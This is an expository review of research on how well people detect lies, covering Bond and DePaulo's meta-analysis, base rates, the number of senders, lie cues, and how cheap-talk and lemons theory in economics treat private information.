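# How well people detect deception, and whether private information stays private in economic games

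## Lies, private information and how detection is measured

Deception detection is the study of how well people can tell when someone is lying to them. Psychologists have run experiments on it since the early 1940s. In much of this work, a person with no polygraph or special training briefly watches or listens to a stranger and decides whether the stranger is telling the truth.

Economists came to a related question by studying markets. In many transactions, one side has private information, meaning relevant knowledge that the other side lacks. The seller of a used car, for example, knows how often it has broken down, and economists usually assume that the buyer cannot learn this by listening to the seller talk. If people can detect lies even a little, that assumption is partly wrong, and private information is less private than the theory implies. Researchers have since asked both questions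 about the answers of AI systems, which people often have to accept or reject without checking them.

Psychologists and economists run different experiments. Psychologists have some people lie and tell the truth, and have others judge their statements. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, call the first group senders and the second receivers. A receiver typically sorts a series of short statements into lies and truths. Usually half are lies, so a receiver who guesses will get about 50% right.

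In an economic experiment, senders choose for themselves whether to lie, and they can earn money by doing so. In *How private is private information?* (Belot and van de Ven, 2016), a seller learned privately which of two products suited the buyer. The seller earned money only if the buyer chose one particular product, whether or not it was the suitable one. The buyer heard a recommendation, chose a product, and earned money only if it was the suitable one. The buyer never had to say whether the seller was lying, which matters for measurement because a buyer may go along with a claim for reasons other than believing it.

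### What counts as a lie

Philosophers disagree about how to define lying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) treats as traditional a definition that requires the sender to believe the statement is false and to intend that someone else believe it is true. The statement does not actually have to be false. In a short story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner under interrogation tries to mislead his captors by telling them his comrade is hiding in a cemetery. By coincidence, the comrade is there. Under this definition, the prisoner lied even though his statement was true.

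A sincere mistake is the reverse case, a false statement that the sender believes, and it is not a lie. Lie detection and fact-checking can therefore give different results for the same sentence. *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* points out that a politician may believe something patently false. A fact-checker can still mark the statement false, but a perfect lie detector would not flag it.

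People can also deceive without lying. In the encyclopedia's example, Mary's boyfriend asks whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she was out with him the night before. Some psychologists define lying broadly enough to include such answers, and even deliberate silence. In *Lying and Deception in Games*, the economist Sobel (2020) distinguishes lying, which depends on the accepted meaning of a message, from deception, which depends on how the audience interprets it.

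Most experiments are designed so that these distinctions don't matter. A seller who has just looked at a card cannot be sincerely mistaken about its colour, so a false claim about it is a lie. Outside the laboratory, the listener's task is harder because a claim may be false through dishonesty or error, and signs of a guilty conscience could at best reveal dishonesty.

### Why economists expect talk to be worthless

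*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) gives the standard account of how private information affects a market. "Lemon" is American slang for a bad car. Suppose that the quality of used cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality. Every car is then worth more to a buyer than to its owner, so every car should be sold.

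But buyers cannot tell one car from another, so all cars sell at a single price. If that price is 1, only owners whose cars are worth 1 or less to them will sell. The average quality on offer is then 0.5, and a car of that quality is worth only 0.75 to a buyer, so nobody pays 1. If the price drops to 0.75, the better of these cars leave the market too, average quality falls to 0.375, and a buyer would pay only about 0.56. At any price p, the average quality is p/2, which is worth three quarters of p to buyers, so no car is sold. Akerlof puts the loss at half a unit of value per car and counts it as a cost of dishonesty, because people who pass off bad goods as good ones drive honest sellers out of business along with themselves.

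Akerlof's argument depends on buyers being unable to tell a good car from a bad one. He notes that identifying quality is an important skill for merchants, and that whoever has it can profit from it. The owner of a good car can't convince buyers just by saying it is good, because the owner of a lemon can say the same.

Economists call such words cheap talk, which Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, defines as communication that is costless, non-binding and unverifiable. It can still be useful. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, imagine a firm, Rayco, that wants to give a job-seeker, Sally, a demanding job if she is able and an undemanding one if she is not. Sally knows her ability, but Rayco thinks the chances are even. If Sally would also be worse off in the wrong job, she has no reason to lie, so Rayco can believe her when she says which kind of worker she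 is.

Suppose the only difference is that Sally now prefers the demanding job whatever her ability, perhaps because it pays better. If some form of words made Rayco more likely to offer her that job, she would use it whether or not she was able. Rayco would therefore learn nothing from her words and would do best to ignore them. In Farrell and Rabin's example, Rayco then always offers the undemanding job, which has the higher expected payoff for Rayco when Sally is equally likely to be able or less able. When she is able, both sides lose by this, because each gets nothing, while the demanding job would have given her 2 and Rayco 1.

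An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own. In a babbling equilibrium, the sender's words have no connection with the facts and the receiver ignores them. Wolitzky (2024) notes in *Lecture 4*, from a course at MIT, that every cheap-talk game has a babbling equilibrium. When the receiver has two options and the sender always wants the same one, no equilibrium is informative. A salesperson with one expensive product to sell is in roughly this position.

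This result holds only in some models. If interests partly coincide, vague claims can be credible where exact ones are not. If the receiver can verify claims, so that a sender may keep quiet but may not lie, theory predicts the opposite extreme. Senders with the best news disclose it, those with the next best news then do so to avoid being taken for something worse, and so on until everything is disclosed. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, places most real situations between the two extremes, because people usually have some reason not to lie, whether the risk of penalties, the effort of falsifying the accounts, or plain dislike of lying. He also notes that experimenters often find more information getting through than cheap-talk theory allows. Farrell and Rabin similarly concede in a footnote that real people seem to lie less, and to question each other less,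 than game theory suggests they should.

A seller's private information might reach a buyer in two ways, each excluded by an assumption that Belot and van de Ven identify as standard in economics. First, some sellers may be honest at their own expense, and then their words are informative by themselves. Economists exclude this by assuming that people reveal what they know only when it pays them. Second, a lying seller may hesitate, smile oddly or tell an inconsistent story. These are examples of cues, which are any features of behaviour or speech that may differ between lies and truths. A buyer who reads cues can separate honest from dishonest sellers even when all of them make the same claim. Economists exclude this by assuming that the uninformed side can infer nothing beyond what the incentives imply. Only reading cues is lie detection in the psychologists' sense. Belot and van de Ven,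 whose game has no equilibrium in which the seller's message is informative, therefore measured detection twice, once for all sellers and once only for sellers who recommended the product that paid them.

### Accuracy, truth bias and the detection gap

Psychologists usually report accuracy as the average of the percentage of truths that receivers judge true and the percentage of lies that they judge false. In the studies that Bond and DePaulo pooled, receivers correctly judged 61% of truths and 47% of lies, for an average of 54%.

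Receivers correctly judged 61% of truths but only 47% of lies. This gap reflects truth bias, the tendency to judge statements true more often than false, whether or not they are true. Receivers believed the other 53% of lies, so with equal numbers of lies and truths they judged (61 + 53)/2 = 57% of all statements true. An unbiased receiver would have judged half of them true. A receiver who believes everything needs no skill to get every truth right, but gets every lie wrong, for an accuracy of 50%, the same as tossing a coin.

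Belot and van de Ven use a different measure, the detection gap, which they write as D. It is the difference between how often receivers accept a claim when it is true and how often they accept it when it is false:

D = (share of true claims accepted) − (share of false claims accepted)

A receiver who guesses accepts true and false claims equally often, so D is 0. A receiver who accepts every true claim and no false one has a D of 1, and a negative D means doing worse than guessing. In a market, a D of 0.10 means that sellers whose product suits the buyer make the sale 10 percentage points more often than sellers whose product does not.

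The psychologists' figures convert easily. Receivers accepted 61% of truths and 53% of lies, so D = 0.61 − 0.53 = 0.08. (Bond and DePaulo's unrounded percentages, 61.34 and 47.55, give 0.089.) The conversion works in general. Write T for the share of truths accepted and F for the share of lies accepted. The share of lies judged correctly is then 1 − F, and

accuracy = (T + 1 − F)/2 = (1 + D)/2

Read the other way, D is twice the accuracy minus 1.

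| Accuracy | Detection gap (D) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 54% | 0.08 |
| 60% | 0.20 |
| 75% | 0.50 |
| 100% | 1 |

The same result can sound quite different on the two scales. Readers may compare "54% correct" with an exam mark and the equivalent "gap of 0.08" with zero.

Measuring how well people tell truths from lies requires both the share of true statements they believe and the share of lies they believe. In an experiment in *Autism and detecting verbal truth and lies*, participants believed 135 of 195 true statements (69%) and 129 of 199 lies (65%). The detection gap is about 0.04 and the accuracy about 52%, so the 69% alone would overstate their skill.

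Random guessing gives a D of 0 however trusting the guesser is, but D understates the ability of a receiver who has some skill at telling lies from truths and accepts every claim she is unsure about. Belot and van de Ven raise this problem about their buyers, some of whom may have accepted doubtful recommendations because at least the seller would then earn something. Psychologists deal with the problem by using d′ ("d-prime"), which treats every statement as leaving an impression of honesty and measures the difference between the average impressions left by truths and by lies, in standard deviations. This difference does not depend on how honest a statement must seem before the receiver believes it, so d′ stays the same when she becomes more trusting or more suspicious. The mean d′ in Bond and DePaulo's data is 0.24, which corresponds to an accuracy of at most 54.8%.

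### When lies are rare, and when they are common

The base rate is the share of statements in a setting that are lies. Of the 384 groups of receivers in Bond and DePaulo's data, 343 judged exactly half lies and half truths. Few settings outside a laboratory are like that, and the communication researcher Timothy Levine has long argued that results from an even mix do not carry over to other mixes. With Hee Sun Park he proposed a simple probability model, which Levine, in *Deception and Deception Detection*, sets out in words:

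share judged correctly = (share of truths × accuracy on truths) + (share of lies × accuracy on lies)

With 61% and 47% as the two accuracies, the formula gives the following.

| Lies among all statements | Calculation | Judged correctly | Correct if the receiver believes everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 × 0.61 + 0.10 × 0.47 | 59.6% | 90% |
| 50% | 0.50 × 0.61 + 0.50 × 0.47 | 54.0% | 50% |
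| 90% | 0.10 × 0.61 + 0.90 × 0.47 | 48.4% | 10% |

The receiver is equally good at telling lies from truths in all three rows, with a detection gap of 0.08. The share judged correctly changes only because the mix of statements does. The receiver leans towards belief, which is right more often when most people are honest. Accuracy as defined above gives truths and lies equal weight and stays at 54% in every row, so it is the better number for comparing studies. The share judged correctly is what matters to a person who has to act on the judgments.

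The last column shows that when one statement in ten is a lie, a receiver who tries to detect lies does far worse than one who never tries. Out of 100 statements, the receiver will label about 40 as lies, but fewer than 5 of those are lies and the other 35 or so are honest. When nine statements in ten are lies, more than 90% of the receiver's accusations are correct, even though the receiver's skill is the same.

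The formula is correct as arithmetic, but its forecasts can be wrong because it assumes that the 61% and the 47% stay the same when the mix of honest and dishonest statements changes. Levine, Clare and colleagues, in *The Effects of Truth-Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy*, varied the mix in three experiments with a total of 568 participants. The share of correct judgments rose linearly with the share of honest statements, both for people who took part in the conversation and for people who only watched.

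Supporters of a rival account, interpersonal deception theory, do not consider the question settled. *Base Rates, Deception Detection, and Deception Theory* describes them as holding that people are sensitive to whether others are telling the truth, and that live interaction changes how much the base rate matters. The three experiments are evidence against the claim about interaction. The experiments are less informative about a buyer who knows in advance that every seller profits from making the same claim. Such a buyer has reason to be less trusting before anyone speaks, and would then catch more than 47% of lies and believe fewer than 61% of truths.

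## Bond and DePaulo's meta-analysis of lie detection

The 54% figure comes from Bond and DePaulo's meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of many earlier ones. Previous reviews had given conflicting impressions. Two reviewers had averaged percentages of correct judgments, one from 10 experiments and the other from 39. Both got about 57%, and most psychologists concluded that people are bad at detecting lies. Other reviewers had pooled experiments in which receivers rated honesty on a scale, and their results suggested an ability that was unusually strong by the standards of social psychology. Bond and DePaulo combined both kinds of experiment to find out which impression was right.

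### The experiments in the pool

Bond and DePaulo looked for every English-language report available before September 2005 that measured how accurately people tell lies from truths. They found 206, the oldest from 1941. Of these, 133 were published and 73 were not. Journals may prefer striking results, but average accuracy was 53.2% in the published reports and 53.8% in the unpublished ones, so selective publication does not seem to have inflated the overall figure.

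The reports cover 24,483 receivers, who judged 6,651 statements by 4,435 senders. The receivers form 384 separate groups, each counted as one data point. There are only 177 groups of senders, because researchers often showed the same recordings to several groups of receivers. One group of senders had 13 audiences.

Bond and DePaulo wanted to measure how well unaided people judge strangers, so they left out experiments that trained receivers, told them what to watch for, or gave them polygraph records or scoring systems. They also left out participants under 17 and experiments in which senders and receivers already knew each other, receivers judged only lies or only truths, or senders played an imaginary character. The 54% accuracy rate therefore does not cover a parent questioning a child or a detective with a case file.

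In a typical experiment, about 41 receivers each judged 16 statements, one from each of 16 senders. A statement lasted 52 seconds, and receivers usually watched it on video with sound. In about 40% of the samples, the senders had a special reason to want to be believed. Only about 12% of receiver samples had any incentive to detect the lies, which makes the results harder to apply to markets, where a buyer loses money by believing a dishonest seller. Bond and DePaulo recorded whether receivers had an incentive, but they did not include it among the six factors whose effects they estimated, so their analysis does not show whether people detect lies better when they have a reason to.

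### How accurate receivers were

In 292 samples, receivers sorted statements into lies and truths. On average, they judged 53.98% of the statements correctly, or 53.46% when more precise results get more weight. Accuracy was between 50% and 58% in the middle half of the samples, and ranged from 31% to 73% across all of them.

Bond and DePaulo estimate that 45% of the variance between samples comes from chance differences in which receivers took part. Without this chance variation, the standard deviation would be about 4.5 percentage points. If the underlying accuracies follow a bell curve, about 95% of them lie between 45% and 63%, which corresponds to a detection gap between −0.10 and 0.26. Some experimental conditions may therefore be noticeably easier than others, but hardly any would let a receiver rely on her judgment of a single statement.

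Chance affects the results of small experiments most. If true accuracy is 54%, the result of an experiment with 50 judgments has a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points, so about one in forty such experiments will yield an accuracy of 68% or more by chance. In the largest experiment in the pool, 161 receivers made 10,304 judgments, 54.3% of which were correct. When Bond and DePaulo plotted accuracy against the number of judgments, the points formed a funnel, with small experiments scattered widely and large ones close to the average.

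Bond and DePaulo conclude that chance is the most plausible explanation for the occasional score of around 70%, which researchers have sometimes announced as a discovery. Such scores come from tests with few statements, and only some receivers, or some tests, reach them. Paul Ekman and Maureen O'Sullivan reported that Secret Service agents were unusually good at detecting lies. *The effect of statement type and repetition on deception detection* recounts that critics, including Bond, have also called such findings about gifted groups a statistical fluke.

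Experiments differ more in how trusting the receivers are than in how skilled they are. In the 207 samples with the necessary data, receivers judged 57% of statements true on average. After removing chance variation, the standard deviation between studies was 8.1 percentage points for this share and 4.5 for accuracy. The share of statements judged true was almost uncorrelated with accuracy (−0.008). Where receivers caught more lies, they usually also disbelieved more truths (a correlation of −0.53 between accuracy on lies and accuracy on truths). If an experimenter reports only that participants caught 60% of the lies, the participants may therefore have been suspicious rather than perceptive.

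Receivers disbelieved nearly 40% of true statements, though every sender was trying to seem honest. When receivers called a statement a lie, they were right 55.8% of the time, slightly more often than when they called one true (54.1%). Truth bias can produce this difference, because a receiver who leans towards belief calls a statement a lie only when her impression of dishonesty is fairly strong. Both accuracy rates come from samples that judged equal numbers of lies and truths, and they would change if the proportion of lies changed.

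### Why the same result can look large

Bond and DePaulo also describe people's ability to detect lies as "nontrivial". They base this on the standardised mean difference, or d, which psychologists use to compare results from different scales. For lie detection, d is the detection gap divided by the standard deviation among receivers. It averages 0.39 over all 384 samples, larger than about 60% of the effects in a compilation of 474 lines of research in social psychology. The average in the experiments with rating scales is 0.34, less than half of what the earlier reviews of such experiments reported.

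A detection gap of 0.08 can become a d of about 0.4 because receivers differ so little from one another. Suppose that every receiver has a 61% chance of believing any truth and a 53% chance of believing any lie, and that each judges eight truths and eight lies. All receivers then have the same skill, and only luck makes their scores differ. The standard deviation in the share of statements they believe is about 0.175, so

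d = 0.08 / 0.175 ≈ 0.46

If each receiver instead judges 32 truths and 32 lies, chance affects their scores less, so the standard deviation halves and d doubles to about 0.92, even though the receivers are no better at detecting lies. With only one truth and one lie each, d would be about 0.16.

A respectable d shows that receivers consistently beat guessing, but not by how much. The detection gap is more useful to a buyer facing one seller. Like the detection gap, the d′ of 0.24 does not grow with the length of the test. The two descriptions of the evidence are compatible, because people reliably do better than a coin toss but only by a small margin.

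### What makes lies easier or harder to detect

Bond and DePaulo examined six factors using two kinds of evidence. Within-study evidence comes from experiments in which researchers varied the factor, for example by showing some receivers a silent video and others the same video with sound. These comparisons are controlled, but some factors have few of them. Between-study evidence comes from comparing experiments that happened to differ in the factor. It draws on more data, but the experiments may also differ in other ways, and statistical adjustment can remove only the differences that the analysts recorded.

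In the table, a positive d means accuracy was higher in the condition named first. An overall d of about 0.4 corresponds to accuracy about four percentage points above guessing, so a d of 0.1 is very roughly one percentage point.

| Comparison | Within studies (d) | Between studies | Between studies, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video with sound / silent video | 0.44 | 54.0% / 50.5% | 54.0% / 50.4% |
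| Motivated / unmotivated sender | 0.17 | 53.9% / 53.4% | 53.3% / 53.4% |
| Unprepared / prepared sender | 0.14 | 53.2% / 53.7% | 53.1% / 53.8% |
| Prior exposure to the sender / none | 0.24 | 54.2% / 53.4% | 54.6% / 53.1% |
| Receiver talks with the sender / only observes | 0.08 (not significant) | 52.3% / 54.1% | 52.8% / 54.0% |
| Expert / non-expert receiver | −0.03 (not significant) | 54.5% / 53.3% | 53.8% / 53.3% |

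**Medium.** Sound makes the clearest difference, and both kinds of evidence show it. Receivers who watch silent video do hardly better than guessing. Those who read a transcript do better (d = 0.28), and as far as the controlled comparisons can show, they do no worse than those who hear the sender or both see and hear. The useful information therefore seems to be mostly in what people say, and seeing them adds little. Ekman and Wallace Friesen predicted in 1969 that liars would control their faces but give themselves away with their bodies, especially their legs and feet. Receivers who saw only faces did no better than guessing (d = 0.01), as predicted, but neither did those who saw only bodies (d = −0.15). Only nine samples of receivers were shown bodies alone, which is too few to settle the question.

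**The sender's motivation.** In 20 studies that varied how much senders wanted to be believed, receivers told lies from truths slightly better when the senders were motivated. Comparisons between studies show no such advantage, but in them receivers judged 57% of statements true when senders had no special motivation and 53% when they had some. In silent video the share fell from 54% to 47%, while in sound recordings motivation made no significant difference. An honest person with a lot at stake, such as a seller who badly needs the sale, may therefore look less honest for that reason alone.

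**Preparation.** In 24 controlled comparisons from 15 studies, lies were a little harder to detect when senders had time to prepare, and prepared senders also seemed more truthful. Comparisons between studies gave mixed results, but they deserve less weight because researchers who give senders time to prepare may also differ in what they ask them to lie about. A salesperson who gives the same pitch every day counts as prepared.

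In controlled comparisons, receivers with prior exposure to the sender judged 55.9% of statements correctly, against 52.3% for receivers without it. Bond and DePaulo counted receivers as exposed if they had seen the sender beforehand, judged at least eight statements by the same sender, or had to choose which of two statements by the same sender was the lie. In each case the receiver has something to compare a statement with. Across studies, exposed receivers were also more trusting, judging 58% of statements true, compared with 56% for unexposed receivers.

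People are more likely to believe a sender when they talk with the sender themselves. They judged 65% of statements true, compared with 56% for people who watched a sender talk to somebody else. Five studies that compared the two roles directly also found more trust among the conversation partners. It is less certain whether interaction reduces accuracy. Conversation partners score about two percentage points lower across studies, but their average comes from only 18 samples, and the controlled comparisons show no significant difference. A buyer who meets a seller in person may therefore become more trusting but no better at telling which sellers to trust.

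**Expertise.** The pool includes 2,842 people whose work is supposed to give them practice at detecting lies, among them police officers, judges, customs officials, psychiatrists, job interviewers and auditors. In 19 studies, experts and other people judged the same statements, and the experts did very slightly worse. The 95% confidence interval for d runs from −0.105 to 0.055, so an advantage of even one percentage point is unlikely. Experts do score about a point higher in comparisons between different studies, but adjusting for other factors removes more than half of this lead. They also tend to be more suspicious, judging 52% of statements true compared with 56% for other people, although the difference is not significant in the studies that tested both groups.

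Accuracy is below 60% even in the most favourable conditions in the table. Some of the effects could add up, for example when a receiver hears an unprepared sender she has encountered before, but the six separate comparisons do not measure her accuracy in that case.

### The double-standard explanation

Bond and DePaulo interpret these results in terms of what they call a double standard, in which people judge other people's lies more severely than their own. People usually see their own lies as a practical matter, an omission or exaggeration that the situation required, and feel little guilt about them. But when college students rated 555 words for personality traits, they gave "liar" the lowest rating. People also imagine that a liar must feel ashamed and afraid of exposure, and therefore fidgets and avoids eye contact. Researchers have found this stereotype all over the world.

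A receiver who looks for signs of torment will believe most liars, because most liars are not tormented. She will also disbelieve some honest people who look nervous because they have a lot at stake in being believed. She will hesitate to call any statement a lie, because that comes close to calling the speaker a liar. This hesitation should be strongest towards people she has met or is talking to, which fits the results on exposure and interaction. Experts may hesitate less, since they usually judge people outside their own circle, such as suspects.

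The double-standard explanation fits the results on trust better than those on accuracy. If high stakes make honest and dishonest senders look equally guilty, they should not make it easier for receivers to tell the two apart. Yet in the controlled comparisons, receivers did so slightly better when the senders were motivated. DePaulo and her colleagues had earlier predicted this, arguing that people who try hard to get away with a lie tend to give themselves away. The best evidence for the double standard is that motivation harms credibility in silent video but not in sound recordings, since the stereotype of a liar is mostly visual. However, that finding comes from comparing different experiments.

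Bond and DePaulo also did not set out to test the double standard. They consider it too obvious to need a test and take it as their starting point. Their data do not include a measure of what receivers thought liars look like, so other explanations of truth bias remain possible. For instance, senders may be partly responsible, because liars and honest people both try to appear truthful, and the data do not separate the senders' contribution from the receivers'.

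The article closes with a suggestion closer to economics, that liars and the people who try to catch them may have reached a balance. If liars were much more successful, more people would lie, and if receivers were much better at detection, few would try to lie. Bond and DePaulo do not develop this into a model. The idea would explain why both sides fail so often, but not why accuracy is near 54% in experiments where most senders lie because a researcher asked them to.

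### Why the number of senders matters

Psychologists usually judge the size of a lie-detection experiment by its number of receivers. Levine, Daiku and Masip (2022), in *The Number of Senders and Total Judgments Matter More Than Sample Size*, argue that this number matters least. They used data from 50 people who each answered eight short questions, on topics such as their favourite holiday destination or their parents' jobs. Each person lied in four answers, told the truth in the other four, and then judged everyone else's answers. This produced 19,348 usable judgments, nearly twice as many as in the largest experiment in Bond and DePaulo's pool. Average accuracy was 55%.

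The 50 people differed little in how accurately they judged others as receivers, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. They differed more in how accurately others judged them as senders, with a standard deviation of 8 points. Some people look honest when they lie, and others look dishonest when they tell the truth. An experiment with few senders may include mostly one kind, and adding receivers will not correct this, because they all see the same unrepresentative senders.

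To measure the effect, Levine, Daiku and Masip drew thousands of simulated experiments from these data. They kept the number of judgments at 1,000 and varied the numbers of receivers and senders.

| Receivers | Senders | Standard deviation of the result |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 6.0 points |
| 50 | 20 | 2.1 points |
| 1 | 1,000 | 2.8 points |

An experiment with 1,000 receivers and one sender could easily produce an accuracy of 43% or 67%. A researcher who treated the 1,000 judgments as independent would mistake either result for strong evidence. Levine, Daiku and Masip advise against experiments with fewer than 200 judgments, recommend at least 500, and suggest at least 20 senders for 50 receivers. An experiment with the median numbers of senders and receivers in Bond and DePaulo's pool yields about 660 judgments, more than the recommended 500, but has only 16 senders.

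The problem is worse when each receiver interviews one sender and makes one judgment, because 50 receivers produce only 50 judgments. By Levine, Daiku and Masip's count, about 40% of the human lie-detection studies in a 2017 meta-analysis by Aldert Vrij and colleagues used this design. In the simulations, even 1,000 receivers who make one judgment each do not give a stable result if they all judge the same person.

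Their argument also changes how to read the 4.5-point spread between studies. Bond and DePaulo removed the variation that comes from the choice of receivers, but not from the choice of senders. If senders differ by 8 points, as in the data behind the simulations, choosing 16 of them at random shifts an experiment's average by about 8/√16 = 2 points. Some of the apparent difference between easy and hard conditions may therefore come from whom the researchers happened to film. The 2-point figure is rough, because the simulations draw on only one set of 50 people telling minor lies about themselves.

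Truth bias, by contrast, varied about as much as believability. Among the same 50 people, the standard deviation was 9 points for how trusting they were and 8 points for how believable they were. An experimenter who wants to measure trust needs many receivers as well as many senders.

### One average or two rates

In *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research*, Levine and Serota (2025) reanalysed Bond and DePaulo's meta-analysis, starting from truth-default theory, Levine's account of why people usually believe one another. They shift the focus to truth bias, the veracity effect, and the consequences of using equal numbers of lies and truths in almost every experiment. The veracity effect is the difference between accuracy on truths and accuracy on lies, which is 13.7 percentage points in Bond and DePaulo's figures (61.3% for truths and 47.6% for lies).

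Truth bias and the veracity effect are closely connected. With T and F again standing for the shares of truths and lies that receivers believe,

veracity effect = T − (1 − F) = T + F − 1

When half the statements are true, receivers judge (T + F)/2 of all statements true, where T is the share of truths they judge true and F is the share of lies they judge true. The veracity effect, their accuracy on truths minus their accuracy on lies, is therefore twice the amount by which (T + F)/2 exceeds one half. Receivers who judge 57% of statements true must be 14 percentage points more accurate on truths than on lies, however skilled they are.

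This approach focuses on the two rates behind the 54% average. The second rate alone shows how often liars succeed. Bond and DePaulo doubted that the two rates would stay the same across settings. People have some idea of where to expect lies. Liars also have some idea of where people are trusting, so those who can choose their setting should pick such a place, where they would succeed more often than the laboratory average suggests.

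Markowitz and Levine (2026), in *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, still used Bond and DePaulo's average as the human benchmark when they tested language models as lie detectors. They noted that their test material contained far more lies than everyday conversation does.

### Judging on the spot and finding out later

Critics have long objected that laboratory lies are trivial, or that senders and receivers do not really interact. Bond and DePaulo think researchers have largely answered these objections by studying murderers' lies, lies told during criminal interrogations and lies between lovers. Accuracy in detecting these lies has stayed within a few points of 50%.

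Bond and DePaulo take three other limitations more seriously. First, receivers must decide on the spot, with no chance to gather more information. Second, they do not learn what the sender stands to gain, which can affect whether people believe a speaker. Jurors, for instance, discount an expert witness's testimony after hearing that the witness received a fee. Third, experimenters tell people to lie, so even those who hate lying must do it. Outside the laboratory, some people lie much more than others, and a receiver may be able to sense who they are, but this does not help when lies are assigned. Economic games such as Belot and van de Ven's avoid the third limitation because senders decide for themselves whether to lie.

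Bond and DePaulo suggest that with such additional information, people may one day break what they call the 90% barrier. In *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026) pooled results from 97 datasets and found that computer analysis of the words alone had an average accuracy of 74.4%, well below 90%.

People seem to rely on information beyond the liar's behaviour when they catch lies in everyday life. In 2002, Hee Sun Park, Levine and colleagues asked students to recall a lie they had detected and explain how they had found out. Few mentioned how the liar had behaved at the time. *Do people detect deception the way they think they do?* (Sánchez and Masip, 2020) reports that the students had typically learned the truth later, from other people, physical evidence, a confession, or a conflict with something they knew. The delay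 could be days, weeks or even months.

Later studies confirmed this pattern, but Sánchez and Masip only partly reproduced it. They asked 70 students how lies can be detected, and then how they had detected lies themselves. Among the 26 who described one particular lie, the share who mentioned evidence, other people's reports or similar information rose from 19% in the first answer to 73% in the second. People's experience of detecting lies thus differs from their general beliefs about it. But 81% of these 26 students also mentioned the liar's behaviour in the second answer, and the group listed more behavioural signs than other clues.

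Such recollections cannot replace the 54% figure, because people can recall only the lies they discovered. The recollections omit successful lies and honest statements that people wrongly took for lies and never checked. People may also overestimate the role of evidence in exposing a lie. A receiver who found an incriminating receipt may have looked for it because the story sounded odd.

The recollections do support a narrower reading of the laboratory results. Levine, Daiku and Masip warn that the 54% figure measures how people perform under conventional experimental conditions, and doesn't establish that they are poor lie detectors everywhere. But many purchases resemble the laboratory in one important respect, because a buyer deciding whether to pay often has little to go on except what the seller says and how he says it. Evidence that turns up weeks later may help her get her money back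 or warn other people, but she doesn't have it when she decides.

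## Why people miss lies

Psychologists have two main explanations for why people detect lies so poorly when they have only a stranger's words and manner to go on. People may look for the wrong cues, such as averted eyes, in which case training could help. Or liars and honest people may behave so much alike that even the right cues would help little, and people would need a way to make liars give more away. Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, tested both explanations in four meta-analyses and concluded that weak cues are the bigger problem.

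### The lens model

Hartwig and Bond used the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik developed for judgments about things people cannot observe directly. A doctor cannot see a cancer, for example, and has to infer it from symptoms. In lie detection the hidden fact is whether the sender is lying, and the receiver infers it from cues such as the amount of detail in a statement. Three correlations describe how well this works. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship.)

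1. How well the cues predict lying. Researchers measure several cues in each statement and find the weighted combination that best predicts which statements are lies. R_lie is the correlation between these predictions and the truth.
2. How well the same cues predict what receivers think. Researchers repeat the procedure with receivers' judgments in place of the truth. The resulting correlation, R_judge, is close to 1 if receivers respond to the cues consistently. It is lower if they respond erratically or react to something nobody measured.
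3. How closely the two sets of predictions agree. This correlation, G, equals 1 if receivers give each cue the same relative weight as the best formula for predicting lies.

Multiplying the three gives the correlation between receivers' judgments and the truth:

accuracy correlation = R_lie × R_judge × G

A receiver with perfect instincts about cues (G = 1) will still fail to tell lies from truths if the cues barely differ between them. The formula assumes receivers pick up no useful information beyond the measured cues.

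### What makes people suspicious

Hartwig and Bond combined 128 reports, covering 4,638 senders and 18,837 receivers, to find out which cues are associated with suspicion. They had data on 66 cues and could compare 57 of them with data on actual lying from a 2003 meta-analysis by Bella DePaulo and colleagues. Seven of the cues appear below. A positive number means the cue is more common in lies, or in statements that receivers distrust.

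| Cue | Correlation with lying | Correlation with suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Sender seems competent | −0.02 | −0.59 |
| Sender seems ambivalent or inconsistent | 0.19 | 0.49 |
| Story is plausible | −0.11 | −0.47 |
| Statement is detailed | −0.20 | −0.37 |
| Sender seems nervous | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Sender averts gaze | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Sender makes eye contact | 0.00 | −0.15 |

People's accounts of how they spot liars are misleading. In a survey of 58 countries, averted gaze was the most common answer in 51. Yet 30 of the 66 cues studied are more closely associated with suspicion than averted gaze is, and eye contact is less closely associated with it than most. People mainly distrust speakers who seem incompetent or ambivalent and whose stories sound implausible, though they seldom mention these cues when researchers ask. Hartwig and Bond infer that people's intuitions about deception are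 better than their explicit beliefs.

Receivers' suspicions also tend to follow the right cues. Across the 57 cues, those more closely linked to lying were also more closely linked to suspicion, with a correlation of 0.59. The correlation was 0.72 in 25 groups of senders for whom the same researchers had measured both links. Receivers' main error is to overreact to cues, which had an average link of 0.25 with suspicion but only 0.09 with lying. When Hartwig and Bond scaled down the suspicion figures to allow for this overreaction, only arm movements still differed significantly in their links to suspicion and lying.

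Competence is a possible exception. It has the strongest link with suspicion of any cue and almost none with lying, so it looks like a cue that people wrongly rely on. But the estimate for lying comes from only 90 senders, and suspicion may affect ratings of competence rather than the reverse, because a receiver who has already decided that someone is lying may rate that person as less competent.

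### Weak cues limit accuracy most

Putting their averages into the formula, Hartwig and Bond obtained

0.36 × 0.63 × 0.93 = 0.21

The correlation of 0.21 is a different measure from the detection gap, which is 0.08 in Bond and DePaulo's data. The correlation is higher because many of the judgments behind such correlations are ratings or averages over several receivers, which contain less chance variation than one person's verdict on one statement.

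According to the formula, if receivers weighted the cues perfectly, their accuracy correlation would rise only from 0.21 to 0.36 × 0.63 = 0.23. If they kept their present weights but applied them with complete consistency, it would reach 0.33. In 249 studies of other kinds of judgment, cues predicted the hidden fact with an average correlation of 0.80. With cues that good, receivers would reach 0.47 at their present weights and consistency.

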